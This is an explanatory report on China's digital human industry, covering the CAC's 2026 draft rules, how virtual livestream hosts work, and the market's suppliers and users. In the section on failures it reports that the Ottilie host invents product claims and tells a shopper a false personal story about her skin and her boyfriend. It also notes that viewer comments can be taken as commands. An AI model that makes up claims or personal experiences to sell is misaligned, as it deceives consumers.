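# China's commercial digital human industry and the 2026 draft rules

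## What are digital humans, and what did China's regulator propose in April 2026?

A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks, speaks and behaves like a person. Chinese companies use them to host shopping broadcasts, appear in advertisements and front social media accounts. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for digital humans.

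A digital human can host a shopping broadcast with no person in the studio. Someone who opens a shopping app at three in the morning might see what looks like a young woman in an apron behind a row of rice cookers. The host greets new arrivals, describes the features of the cheapest model and mentions a coupon. When a viewer types a question about the warranty, the host answers in the same friendly voice. Viewers can order through a button under the video. A computer runs the broadcast, using a face and voice that may come from an employee who recorded footage weeks earlier or from no particular person.

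Digital humans appeal to businesses because they can work around the clock, cost little to train and are easy to copy, Chen Bing (陈兵, 2026) writes in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, an essay for the business news outlet Yicai. Chen, a law professor at Nankai University, also points to uses outside shopping, such as guiding people through government services and keeping patients company.

### The definition, piece by piece

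The CAC's draft uses the longer term "digital virtual human" (数字虚拟人) and defines it in the supplementary provisions. Huang Chunlin (黄春林), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's compliance guide for retailers, reproduces the wording. In English it comes to roughly this: a virtual digital image that

- exists in the non-physical world;
- relies on computer graphics, digital image processing, artificial intelligence or similar technology;
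- runs on either "real-person driving" or "computational driving";
- simulates human appearance; and
- has a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact, a personality or other such features.

The non-physical setting excludes robots. *虚拟数字人系列之一* (He, Song and colleagues, 何军、宋薇), an older overview for the law firm Han Kun, notes that a digital human needs a screen or some other display to exist, unlike a robot or android, which has a body. Chinese regulators have treated the two separately in practice. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 段志超、王雨婷, 2026) describes a burst of rule-making in the spring of 2026, in which the industry ministry issued standards for humanoid robots while the CAC took on virtual figures. A humanoid robot handing out samples at a trade fair would therefore fall outside the draft, even if it ran the same speech software as a virtual host.

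A digital human must also have a human appearance, which rules out voice assistants with no face and customer-service chatbots that only type. The likeness need not be photographic. Huang counts cartoon characters, most of them mascots that brands have created for themselves, alongside realistic figures modelled on performers, employees or influencers. The real person whose face, voice or manner a digital human copies is called the source person. The wording is less clear about how human a cartoon has to look, for example, whether a talking tiger in a chef's hat would count.

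The two kinds of driving differ in who or what controls the figure from moment to moment. In real-person driving, an unseen performer controls the figure's movements through motion capture, and software maps the performer's voice onto it. In computational driving, a model generates the speech and movement, or the figure follows a script prepared in advance. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, calls these "real-human or algorithm driving modes".

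That clause makes the category wider than much English-language coverage, such as MLex's *China issues draft rules to tighten oversight of AI virtual humans* (2026), suggests. Most of the concern behind the draft is about AI, but the definition lists AI as only one of several technologies, joined by "or". An animated character performed by a live actor without any AI therefore also fits.

Another "or" in the list of features probably matters more for advertising. Before the draft, He and colleagues had described digital humans as interactive figures. Under the CAC's wording, a voice or some behaviour appears to be enough, and Huang's guide accordingly includes digital humans that cannot interact and serve only for one-way display. Most advertisements aren't interactive, so a definition that required interaction would have excluded them. A computer-made model in a still poster is harder to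 classify because it has a human appearance but no voice or movement. Whether it has a "personality" may depend on whether the brand has given it a name and a backstory.

### Selling by livestream

Livestream e-commerce means selling goods or services during a live video or audio broadcast. It resembles a television shopping channel on a phone, but viewers can ask the host about sizes or delivery and order in the same app while they watch. The seller can also change the offer during the broadcast. These broadcasts run on apps such as Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Taobao (an online marketplace), and WeChat Channels (the video feed inside China's main messaging app).

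China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), and the CAC defined the parties involved in a livestream sales broadcast in their *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), measures on livestream e-commerce that took effect on 1 February 2026. The platform supplies the online venue and matches buyers with sellers. The livestream operator is the person or company that opens the broadcast room, typically through an account on the platform, and anyone who runs a room on another's behalf takes on the same duties. The host presents the goods to the public. An agency may plan the show, train the host or provide technical support.

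In that list, the host is by definition a natural person, so a virtual host can't fill that legal role. The operator and the platform are still involved, and often an agency is too.

### Three commercial uses

A virtual host is a digital human that presents goods in a shopping livestream, like the figure with the rice cookers. The seller is mostly buying labour, the hours of talking that no employee has to do, and viewers may never learn the host's name. Virtual hosts belong to a class that He and colleagues call service-type digital humans, which are meant to take over work from people.

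An advertising avatar is a digital human that a brand uses in advertising videos, posters or endorsements. The brand may be paying partly for the face itself. The second class described by He and colleagues, identity-type digital humans, covers figures that matter because of who they are. Some are doubles of living celebrities, such as "Meet GU", modelled on the freestyle skier Eileen Gu, and a double of the singer and actor Jackson Yee. Others, such as the virtual singers Hatsune Miku and Luo Tianyi, correspond to no particular person. A brand needs the source person's agreement to use a double, whereas an invented character has an owner but no source person.

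A virtual persona is a digital human presented as the owner or face of a social media account. Followers see what appears to be a person's life, opinions or expertise, and the account can earn money through, for example, sponsored posts. Chinese marketers call these personas virtual KOLs, or "key opinion leaders", the local term for influencers. Followers' relationship with a persona lasts longer than a broadcast or an advertisement, and those who mistake it for a real person can form more false beliefs about it.

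These uses overlap. A company can create one figure, build an account around it, use it in a cosmetics advertisement and put it in a shopping livestream. The legal questions change with the use, because a shopping livestream involves an operator and a platform, while an endorsement raises the question of who is vouching for the product.

### The regulator and its draft

The CAC is responsible for online content. Under its separate draft revision of China's general rules for internet information services (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026), the national cyberspace authority coordinates cybersecurity work and enforces online content rules nationwide, the telecommunications authority controls market entry, and the police deal with online crime. Advertising and consumer protection belong mainly to SAMR. A virtual host involves both fields because it is both online content and a sales pitch.

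The CAC's April draft is titled *Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment)*, and the public had until 6 May to respond. It covers digital human services offered to the public in China, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq notes that the draft seems to reach well beyond AI developers, into the commercial chain that includes brands.

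The CAC's stated aim is to promote the "healthy and standardized development" of digital human services while protecting the public interest and order online, as quoted in English in the China Daily report *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026). The draft also encourages the use of digital humans, and Li gives government work and public services as examples. Its restrictions mainly cover labelling, consent and the protection of minors, and respond to concerns about fraud, misleading advertising and the impersonation of public figures.

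CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the most weight to impersonation, starting from people's rights over their name, image and reputation under China's Civil Code. AI lets infringers produce and upload unauthorised content faster and in greater volume than the usual enforcement methods can handle. The tools have also become easy to use. Yu Xun, a law professor whom Li's report quotes from state television, says that ordinary people can now create and publish digital humans, so the law has to be clearer about who is responsible for what. The CAC proposes to divide responsibility among four groups: technology suppliers, providers of digital human services, users who make or publish content with those services, and platforms that carry the content.

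Chen and Li both mention government and public services as the fields where the draft supports demonstration projects. Neither mentions shopping. Companies that use digital humans to sell products may benefit from clearer rules, but the CAC seems more eager to help other users.

### Where the draft stands

A draft for comment (征求意见稿) is the full text of a proposed rule, which a Chinese regulator publishes before adopting it. The draft is not binding. The accompanying notice gives an email address, a postal address and a deadline for public comments. The regulator then revises the text and may adopt it and set an effective date. It can also ask for comments again, as the CAC did in July 2026 with its revision of the general internet rules, after changing the text in response to new legislation and public feedback.

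The time between a draft and its final rules varies widely. The rules on AI companions, meaning services that hold a continuing emotional conversation with the user, were finalized quickly. The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final version came out on 10 April, 75 days after the comment deadline. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭倩, 2026) reported that the CAC and four other government departments issued the rules jointly, and that they took effect on 15 July.

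An earlier set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for media that algorithms generate or alter), took longer. The CAC released the draft in January 2022, and the final version took effect on 10 January 2023, according to the editor's note in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

The digital human draft has not moved quickly. In July 2026 Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, still listed it as "processing consultation". On 5 August Chen urged the authorities to bring the measures into force soon and to add more detailed lists of responsibilities, standards for penalties and implementing rules, which suggests that Chen thought the draft was still incomplete and had not yet been adopted.

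No final version had appeared by 6 December 2026, seven months after comments closed. The AI companion rules took much less time, but the deep synthesis rules took longer than those, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the CAC has dropped the project. The CAC could change the April text in the final version or publish a second draft first. In the meantime, companies that run virtual hosts have to comply with the rules already in force, including the livestream measures of February 2026.

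## How does a virtual host work?

Suppose the company selling the rice cookers wants a virtual host that looks and sounds like one of its employees. It records the employee once, and a supplier turns the recording into a face and a voice that software can control. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may write the sales script. During the broadcast, the software reads the script aloud, moves the lips to match and answers some viewer comments. A human operator may sit nearby, ready to take over.

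The result depends a good deal on whether the company clones a person from video or builds a 3D model, whether a performer or a computer controls the figure, and how much of the broadcast the company prepares in advance.

### Making the figure

A 2D clone is the quick option. It is video of a real person in which software redraws the mouth, and sometimes more, to fit new words. Tencent Cloud, which belongs to the company behind WeChat, sells several grades:

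| Grade | What the customer supplies | Waiting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo avatar | One clear photo from the front | Up to 10 minutes | Generic lips and teeth, and a body that stays still |
| Basic video clone | At least 1 minute of video, with or without clean sound | 1 day for a demo | Generic lips and teeth |
| Clone with the person's own mouth | At least 3 minutes of video from a quiet room | 2 days for a demo | The person's own lip movements and a clearer face |
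| High-precision clone | The same, filmed in 4K | 3 days for a demo | 4K picture for large screens |
| Premium clone | A session in a professional studio | About two weeks | Varied gestures that the customer can insert into the script |

Suppliers check the footage before training on it. In the FAQ for its MetaStudio service, Huawei Cloud (2026) allows one working day for the check, three for training the face and between one and five for the voice. The check compares the person in the video with an identity card, and the customer must also submit a letter of authorisation. 闪剪 (2026), another supplier, asks for a separate authorisation video.

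Decisions made on the day of filming are hard to undo. Huawei can replace the background later only if the employee stood in front of a green screen, and it can't change the clothes. The virtual host's body also repeats the recorded movements in a loop. If the footage includes walking or tossing an object, Huawei advises keeping each finished video under two minutes, because the loop may spoil the effect in a longer one.

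A 3D figure takes more work. At Tencent, an artist first draws the face, hair and clothes for the customer to approve. Modellers then build the figure, attach it to a digital skeleton so it can move, and render it, which means computing the finished picture with light and shadow. Tencent suggests cartoon figures for companies that already have a mascot and realistic ones for brand promotion. A 3D model doesn't depend on old footage, so it can make movements that nobody recorded.

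A virtual host can also copy a performer live, using cameras or body sensors to capture the movements. *AI 虚拟数字人从入门到精通*, a textbook from Tsinghua University Press, treats this human-driven figure as an extension of the computer graphics used in film. The performer can improvise and answer any question a human host could. But the company has to pay the performer for every hour on air, which removes much of the advantage of using a virtual host at three in the morning. Computational driving makes more sense for long, routine broadcasts.

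### Writing the script

A virtual host that talks for hours needs a long script. An undated manual from Wondershare, whose software puts 2D hosts on air, recommends 5,000 to 50,000 Chinese characters. The seller writes the script in rounds, each of which starts with small talk, then covers the company and the product, and ends by offering a discount and urging viewers to order.

How long a script lasts depends on the speaking speed. 中国新闻技术工作者联合会 (2025), an association of news technology workers, uses 180 characters a minute as the baseline in its standard for interactive digital humans, *多模态交互式数智人应用技术要求*. At that speed the host finishes the shortest recommended script in 28 minutes and the longest in a little over four and a half hours, and then has to start again.

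Wondershare's software can also draft the script. The seller types in the product's name, adds selling points and discounts if there are any, and chooses a language and a style. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Click-to-Ask*, describe a more thorough system, which they built with the phone maker OPPO to help human hosts. It works in stages:

1. The software extracts information from product documents, pictures and audio files, and looks up more under the product's name.
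2. A language model removes repetition and irrelevant material, leaving a short record of the price, specifications, main features and service terms.
3. A second model, which also receives the product photos, turns the record into a sales pitch. Its instructions call for little scenes from daily life and emotional cues.
4. A final step rewrites or deletes terms that the platform's rules prohibit.

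The last step cut the average number of prohibited terms per script from 4.36 to 0.36. That still leaves about one for every three scripts, so a person should probably read each script before it is used.

### Turning the script into a talking face

Speech synthesis is the most mature part of the process. Huawei reports that its basic voices pronounce more than 99.6% of characters correctly and its better ones more than 99.8%. Even at 99.8%, a host speaking at the baseline speed could misread a character about every three minutes. Errors matter more in a model name or a price than in a greeting. The customer can fix known errors by substituting another character or adding pronunciation instructions to the text.

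The software then matches the lips to the sound. The simpler method keeps the recorded video and redraws only the area around the mouth, frame by frame. LiveTalking's *Paid Services* page offers an improved version of one such model, wav2lip, which links each frame to its neighbours and draws the teeth more clearly. It runs in real time on a gaming graphics card. Because everything except the mouth comes from the recorded loop, the host may nod at the wrong moment.

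Newer systems generate the whole picture with diffusion models, which start from random visual noise and remove it in steps until the image fits the sound and the person's appearance. This used to be too slow for live video, which at 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame.

Long broadcasts cause a second problem. The model builds each new stretch of video on the one before, so a small flaw in the chin carries over into the next stretch and can grow until the face no longer resembles the employee. Researchers have found several ways round this:

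- *AvatarForcing* (2026) describes a model that works on a short window of frames at once, including some that come slightly later, which gives it a little advance knowledge. It removes the noise in a single step and needs 34 milliseconds per frame.
- Shen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SoulX-FlashTalk*, trained a much larger model to recover from its own accumulated errors. Video starts after 0.87 seconds and runs at 32 frames a second.
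- In *Live Avatar* (2025), a team from Alibaba and Chinese universities split the noise removal among five high-end data-centre chips, so that each handled one step. They reached 45 frames a second, with the first frame after 1.21 seconds.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JoyStreamer-Flash*, needed only one chip. Their model, developed at the online retailer JD, spends extra steps on the opening frames to get a stable start, and runs at 16 frames a second.

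*Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, by July 2026, could generate video of unlimited length while the user directed the character by voice.

For 3D figures, the software can calculate facial movements instead of whole pictures, which takes less computation. The system in *StreamingTalker* (2025) takes about 25 milliseconds and can animate a face at up to 40 frames a second. Hands and arms are harder to animate because, in a live answer, the software has to begin a gesture before it knows how the sentence will end. *Super Star* (2026) addresses this by predicting each movement from the speech so far and the figure's previous motion.

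A 2D host cannot handle a product, for example by lifting the lid of a rice cooker. Wondershare's software instead plays a product clip over the top, middle or bottom third of the screen while the host talks. To go live, the seller picks a background, uses a tick box to choose whether to show an AI label, and sends the video to Douyin or another platform with ordinary streaming software.

### Answering viewers

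The association of news technology workers distinguishes digital humans that respond live from those that play prepared content, and recommends combining the two for shopping livestreams. In a mixed broadcast, the script runs until a viewer asks a question.

The simplest way for a virtual host to answer comments is by keyword. In its manual, Wondershare tells sellers to prepare 10 to 50 sets of questions and answers. If a comment contains "buy" or "order", the host gives one of up to five stored replies, which may include the viewer's nickname. This works well for "How do I buy this?", but "If I buy the new lid, will it fit the old model?" contains the same keyword and would bring up the ordering instructions. According to the manual, automatic answers were available only on Alibaba's international trading site. On Douyin and WeChat Channels, the software could read out a script, but a person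 had to deal with the comments.

A language model can handle questions that nobody scripted. *ICo3D* (2026) describes the full chain for a spoken conversation: speech recognition, a language model, speech synthesis, facial movements and finally the picture. Shoppers usually type, so a virtual host can skip speech recognition. The face and the answers may come from different companies. ZEGO, for example, provides the moving figure and the live video stream, while the customer's own software collects the viewer's question and passes it on. Huawei likewise says that the knowledge base, which Huawei does not supply, interprets the question.

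*Ottilie* (Yuyan Chen, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a host built around a language model. Chen, who founded the company that makes Ottilie, first developed it for Chinese beauty livestreams. Its knowledge base contains the ingredients, suitable skin types, instructions and talking points for 12 skincare products, plus neutral descriptions of 23 ingredients.

When a comment arrives, the software classifies it as a question, a doubt, a compliment or an attack. It searches the knowledge base for a matching product and adds that record to the model's instructions. The model writes six replies, and a scoring program picks one, marking down any that repeat earlier lines or switch to other products. Each reply has a line to speak, a slogan for the screen, a question to keep viewers talking and a prompt to act, such as by claiming a coupon. The host interrupts its script to answer,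 then resumes it.

In tests on a powerful chip, the first sound of an answer came after about 1.6 seconds, and writing the six candidates took most of that time. Chen later put Ottilie on the streaming site Twitch, in English, to promote the company's own software. The first test broadcast, on a cheaper server, had a delay of about 40 seconds between a viewer's message and the spoken answer. Chen cut this to about 10 seconds, partly by limiting the length of replies and having the host speak each sentence as soon as it was ready. The host keeps talking during the delay and reads the viewer's message aloud just before answering, which makes the wait less obvious.

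Ottilie runs with no operator, but many sellers will want one. With Wondershare's software, the operator can press a button and speak into a microphone to drive the figure with their own voice. The operator can also type lines for the host to speak in its usual voice. When the operator finishes, the host returns to the script. Nothing else can be changed during the broadcast, so if the cookers sell out halfway through, the operator has to announce it. The news technology association's standard is stricter and recommends that changes in price and stock reach the host within 10 seconds.

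### What it costs

Tencent Cloud's *Pricing Guide* (2025) lists the figure, the broadcasting service and the interactive service as separate products. To use a figure, a customer must also buy at least one of the services, and a 3D figure needs a separate engine to drive it. Huawei charges a one-time, non-refundable fee for making a clone, and then charges by the number of simultaneous live broadcasts.

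Speech is very cheap. Huawei charges 200 yuan per million characters, or just over 2 yuan per hour of talking at the baseline speed. It also sells new customers a 60-minute trial package of finished video for 19.9 yuan, though that doesn't include training a face. A company that would rather run the software itself can buy LiveTalking's lip-sync model for 2,000 or 3,000 yuan, depending on the resolution.

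Generating the whole picture live costs more, because a single host can need several data-centre chips. Public prices for a basic clone are harder to find, so it isn't clear how much they have changed over the past few years. The simplest clones take only one photo and ten minutes to make.

### Measuring performance

In the guide for retailers, Huang recommends testing a digital human before accepting it from a supplier. The suggested measures include lip-sync accuracy, whether the movements fit, response time and how often the figure stops properly when interrupted. An interruption means talking over the figure in a customer-service call, but in a livestream it is usually a comment that arrives mid-sentence. Ottilie fades out its current sentence over 150 milliseconds when a reply is ready.

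*情智兼备数字人能力要求* (China Society of Image and Graphics, 2026), a voluntary standard in force since February 2026, limits response time in shopping livestreams to one second. Ottilie exceeded that limit in the laboratory, and by a wide margin on air. Under the standard, human judges score how well a figure's movement matches its speech from 1 to 5. A 3 is enough to pass, which allows slight mistiming as long as viewers can still follow what the figure means.

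*StreamEval* (2026), a set of scripted tests published in October, is the broadest comparison of current systems. In the conversation tests, a system passes a turn only if its answer is right, fits the conversation and comes on time. The best system, Vidu S2 Avatar, passed 75% of its turns. The tests include interruptions, but the published score combines them with other turns.

Lip-sync scores ranged from 0 to 94 out of 100. One commercial system scored zero for lip sync despite perfect marks for stability. The systems were weakest at following instructions. When the testers asked for a particular gaze, expression, pose or gesture, the best system produced it 37% of the time and the worst 6%. A seller who wants the host to point at the left-hand cooker at the right moment would do better to record the gesture in advance.

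These results are less useful for shopping because the longest test lasted five minutes, while Chen puts a typical sales broadcast at four to six hours. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how a face holds up over that long. Another limitation is that Tsinghua University had researchers working on both the benchmark and Vidu S1, the predecessor of the system that came first.

### How virtual hosts fail

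Visible failures in a 2D clone include body edges that break up and a picture that drifts or skips, while a 3D model can show holes in its surface or warped textures. Huang warns that poor lip-syncing or slow responses can annoy viewers and may also affect how they judge claims about the product.

Parts of the system unrelated to the face can cause timing faults. In Ottilie's early broadcasts, the stream had a gap at every sentence because the software stopped sending sound while it prepared the next line. Captions appeared more than ten seconds before the host spoke the words. The host could also have fallen silent indefinitely if the language model stalled, so Chen added a 45-second cut-off. When the chip later ran out of memory during a broadcast, the only loss was one unanswered message.

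A language model may also mistake a viewer's comment for a command, and say or do something the seller never intended.

Invented product claims are harder for viewers to detect. In Chen's tests, 14% of Ottilie's answers contained a factual claim that was not in the product catalogue. Without the product record in its instructions, the figure was 57%. General-purpose models that received the same product information ranged from 18% for Grok-4.20 to 62% for Gemini-3.1. Ottilie did worst with hostile comments, where its attempts at humour sometimes led to unsupported claims. The maker ran these tests itself, on a small range of skincare, but even the lowest rate would mean several false or unsupported statements in a busy hour.

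A better catalogue would not prevent every false claim. In one of Chen's examples, a viewer with dry skin asks for a face cream. Ottilie, the virtual host, recommends one from the catalogue and adds that she has dry, sensitive skin herself, that her boyfriend bought her the cream and that their relationship has improved since. Chen presents this as a success, since personal stories build trust and help to sell, but the story is false. The software made it up because Chen had trained it to sell as a friendly human host would.

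## Who sells digital humans, and who uses them?

The company selling the rice cookers can get its virtual host in several ways. It could rent one from a specialist, use one that its shopping platform gives away, or hire an agency to run the whole broadcast. Behind those sellers are companies that supply computing power, AI models and voices, and often a real person who has lent a face. Viewers pay only for the goods. The rest of the money usually moves like this:

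| Who gets paid | Who pays | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, model and voice suppliers | Avatar makers, or sellers that run their own software | By usage, or a one-off price for software |
| Avatar makers | Large companies | A fee for the whole project |
| Avatar makers | Brands and small shops | A subscription, plus charges for hours on air and for each avatar |
| Distributors | Small businesses | A mark-up on the avatar maker's price |
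| Shopping platforms | Merchants | Sometimes nothing for the host itself |
| Agencies | Brands | Typically a service fee, a share of sales, or both |
| Source persons | Brands, agencies or avatar makers | A licence fee, or only their normal wage |

One company can appear in several rows. Tencent, for example, rents out computing power, makes avatars and owns WeChat Channels, where sellers might want to use those avatars.

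### How the money moves

Silicon Intelligence, a digital human maker founded in 2017, gives the most detailed public account of the trade in its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong stock market listing. The company develops its own models but still spent about 210 million yuan on outside cloud computing in 2025, more than a quarter of its revenue. Smaller makers can buy ready-made parts instead, such as Huawei's synthetic voices.

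Silicon Intelligence's large customers, mainly telecoms companies and banks, often want the software on their own machines for security reasons. They pay a one-off licence fee, plus fees for custom work, installation and maintenance. Smaller customers use the software online. They subscribe by the month, quarter or year, pay extra according to their hours on air and the number of avatars, and generally have to pay in advance. A virtual host takes two or three days to deliver.

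The company's video and livestream products generally cost between 55,000 and 650,000 yuan a year. At the lowest price, a shop that broadcasts eight hours every night would pay about 19 yuan an hour, before any usage charges. That is cheap for a presenter, but 55,000 yuan is a lot for a small shop to risk without knowing whether the digital host will sell anything.

Distributors bring in some of the smaller customers. They pay a fixed fee for the right to sell in a particular region and industry, then buy the avatars at a percentage of the guide price. Silicon Intelligence forbids them to sell below that price. It also pays "channel partners" a percentage of each contract they help arrange. In 2025, 13 of these partners earned a total of 18.6 million yuan, roughly 6% of the 309.3 million yuan in revenue from the customers they had introduced.

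Silicon Intelligence says that under its new business model, its software works toward a target such as traffic or sales, and the company takes a cut of the result. This would tie its income more closely to how well the host performs. But the company lists a price of 1,000 to 80,000 yuan per finished minute for automatically produced video, the product that is supposed to embody the new model. Revenue sharing therefore looks more like a plan than an established way of charging.

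### The main suppliers

Silicon Intelligence had 32.2% of the Chinese market for "digital human agents" by 2024 revenue, according to a consultancy. Finet, a financial news site, notes that the company hired that consultancy. Silicon Intelligence has supplied more than 100,000 of these agents. Very little of its business involves selling things on camera. Video and livestream hosts brought in 10.6 million yuan of its 788.8 million yuan in revenue in 2025. Telecoms customers accounted for 69% of revenue, and the biggest product by far was interactive digital humans for jobs such as customer service.

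The livestream business has also been shrinking:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from video and livestream hosts (million yuan) | 45.4 | 26.0 | 10.6 |
| Gross margin on those products | 80.7% | 67.1% | 23.1% |
| Customers, all products | 1,009 | 680 | 431 |
| Distributors at year end | 251 | 157 | 94 |

Silicon Intelligence says it lost customers because it chose to concentrate on large clients, and that its margins fell because of discounts. GMT8 Press' *Cutting Costs, Pressuring Costs, Losing Customers*, written after the company applied for a listing again in May 2026, calls this "false growth" because profitability has worsened while revenue has risen. Both readings may be right, since a company doesn't usually discount a product this heavily if customers are eager to pay full price.

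Competition from the platforms can only make that harder. In December 2025, the online retailer JD made its virtual hosts free for all merchants. That was too late to have caused the specialist's decline, but a shop on JD now has little reason to pay 55,000 yuan for a basic host. JD can afford this because it earns money from merchants in other ways, including sales commissions and advertising.

JD publishes the clearest merchant numbers. In late 2024 it counted more than 9,000 merchants using its digital humans. By March 2026 it claimed more than 70,000, according to Yicai's (2026) report on a company press conference. JD also said a digital host costs one-tenth as much as a human one. The merchant count doesn't separate those who broadcast every day from those who tried the free host once.

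Baidu, best known for its search engine, sells digital humans under a brand it called Huibo Xing until 2026. The product is now called Baidu Yijing and covers livestreams, recorded video and live conversation, according to the investor relations site Roadshowing. An international edition makes advertisements and sales videos for Chinese companies that sell abroad.

Baidu's figures are harder to interpret than JD's. GMT8 Press' *Baidu opens up its DuerOS digital assistant technology to the global market* (2025) relays the company's results for that year's "Double 11" shopping festival in November: the number of livestream rooms grew by 119% from a year earlier, and 83% of hosts used digital humans. The 83% presumably covers only Baidu's own shopping service, not all Chinese livestreaming. Baidu gave no merchant numbers alongside the percentages.

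Alibaba's position is different because it owns Taobao, one of the main places where merchants want to broadcast. Taobao has allowed virtual hosts since August 2024 under a certification scheme, so Alibaba has some control over which ones reach viewers. Alibaba researchers also worked on the Live Avatar system.

Tencent sells avatars too, but in June 2024 its WeChat Channels platform prohibited broadcasts without a real person, including shopping broadcasts by digital humans. Similarly, ByteDance develops AI video tools, but its platform Douyin has banned livestreams that are entirely AI-generated and requires sellers to disclose digital hosts, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026).

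### Virtual hosts on the night shift

Li Jiaqi, the "Lipstick King" of that headline, has sold billions of dollars' worth of beauty products to more than 100 million followers. Li doesn't expect AI to replace human hosts, but told AsiaOne that an AI version could keep viewers company overnight while the real Li rests. Many merchants use virtual hosts in a similar way. Few people shop at three in the morning, so sales might not cover a human host's wage, and without a virtual host there would often be no livestream at that hour.

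Digital hosts tend to sell ordinary goods that are easy to describe. In April 2024, JD's digital double of its founder promoted meat, cooking oil, eggs, milk, air conditioners and televisions on air. Baidu's double of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao did particularly well with food and consumer electronics in June 2025, according to Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025). A shopper can judge most of these goods from a price, a picture and a few specifications, and it matters less that a 2D host can't pick them up.

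Clothes are more difficult. Lu Lin, who hosts broadcasts for the Shanghai agency Romomo, gave AsiaOne the example of a shopper who types in a height and weight. Lu argues that an AI host might answer only with a size, such as medium or large, while a human host would give a more nuanced answer and win the shopper's trust. Lu has an obvious interest in the comparison, and a language model with good product data could probably say more than "medium". But an executive at JD told Yicai that merchants need to upload more after-sales information before the hosts can answer viewers better.

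Small shops may also use virtual hosts because the owner has no employee to spare, no studio, and no wish to talk to a camera for hours. In August 2023 Silicon Intelligence supplied hosts to a farming group in a remote part of China whose tea growers had mostly produced tea for other companies' brands. The growers knew little about online marketing, so the company also trained them.

The company presents this as a success and reports higher sales, but gives no sales figure. It delivered more than 50 standard hosts and three custom ones, which made only 67 broadcasts in total. If each broadcast had one host, the hosts averaged little more than one appearance each. One or two reliable presenters may have been much more useful to the growers than fifty.

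Large brands can afford human hosts, so their reasons for using digital ones are somewhat different. Some hope the novelty will attract younger shoppers, and a virtual host won't embarrass them with a celebrity scandal, Asia News Network reports. Banks also use digital humans. In 2025, one large Chinese bank had Silicon Intelligence make digital clones of its employees in bulk, partly to make videos and partly to broadcast around the clock.

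Zhang Junling, a vice-president at Romomo, told AsiaOne that brands now care more about profit and depend less on celebrities, so agencies compete on their systems and operations. An agency that already writes the scripts and manages the stock can add a virtual host fairly easily, but it may find it harder to justify its fee once the brand can get the same host free from the platform.

### Advertising avatars, borrowed and invented

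A brand that wants a celebrity in its advertisements can license a digital double. The celebrity or their agency sells permission to use the likeness, an avatar maker builds the figure, and the brand pays for both. This appeals to busy stars because the double can appear in a new advertisement without another day of filming. These contracts are rarely public, so it's hard to know whether stars charge less for a double than for appearing in person, or whether they can veto particular scripts.

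Technology companies also use digital doubles of celebrities to advertise their technology, because a celebrity attracts far more attention than an anonymous figure would. In August 2025 Baidu presented a digital version of the actor Daniel Wu that works as an English coach. Deep News' *Baidu Creates a Digital "Daniel Wu" Avatar* (2025) calls it a "new business card" for Baidu's cloud business.

An invented figure takes more effort at the start because nobody has heard of it and, unlike a film star, it brings no fans. The cosmetics brand Florasis introduced a virtual woman in 2021 who shares its Chinese name, Hua Xizi. A brand owns such a character outright, so it has no contract to renew and can keep her the same age for twenty years.

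Much advertising needs only a pleasant presenter, not a star or a mascot. AI-generated actors, which began in online short dramas (serials made for phones), are now moving into this work, according to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026). They generally cost less than human actors, and the producer can change an expression or a movement by editing a text instruction instead of filming the scene again.

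Some of these faces still come from real people. Silicon Intelligence requires its smaller customers to guarantee that they have the rights to any face and voice they provide, and makes them responsible for any infringement. The company therefore doesn't need to negotiate with the person being copied. If that person is an employee, the employer arranges the permission, and nothing in that contract requires extra pay. Silicon Intelligence cloned one agricultural expert from a small amount of video and a large body of writing, so that the double could advise thousands of farmers. It says the expert gained financially but doesn't say how much or who paid.

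### From virtual influencers to mass-made personas

The virtual influencers of about 2021 to 2023 were expensive, and their makers released new material sparingly. AYAYI, a photorealistic woman, appeared on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu in May 2021 and became a "digital employee" of Alibaba that September. Liu Yexi, a make-up artist who can see demons, first appeared on Douyin at the end of October in a short film with cinematic effects. She gained more than a million followers within days.

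Characters like Liu Yexi were expensive to maintain. A human influencer can film breakfast on a phone, but every appearance by a virtual one needed artists and often a performer. Live characters depended on performers even more. A-SOUL, a virtual girl group from ByteDance and the entertainment company Yuehua, had a real person behind each of its five members. When one member, Carol, stopped performing in May 2022, fans protested over what they believed were long hours and low pay for the woman who played her.

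Interest in these characters faded along with interest in the metaverse, the shared virtual world that many technology companies were then promoting. It isn't clear how many of them still cover their costs. Cheaper AI tools have since removed much of the advantage that well-funded studios had. Shen Yang, who directs a metaverse laboratory at Tsinghua University, estimates that a short video that took five people three months in 2024 now takes one person a day or two (Tech Times UK, *Chinese Workers Are Being Forced to Create AI Versions of Themselves*, 2026).

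Individuals can therefore run a persona on their own. Jin Yu, a comedian in Beijing, performs through an AI avatar. Associated Press' *From stand-up to virtual singers, AI is reshaping entertainment in China* (2026) presents Jin as one of a growing group of creators who can now afford production. The act still depends on the comedian's own skill, so at this end of the market the persona remains one person's work.

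Companies also use software to produce digital human accounts in bulk. Silicon Intelligence runs at least five accounts under the name Da Sima, with titles that translate roughly as "Da Sima Chats About Tech" and "Da Sima Talks Tech". They use the name of the company's founder, Sima Huapeng, and have more than 11 million followers in total, though that figure may count some people more than once.

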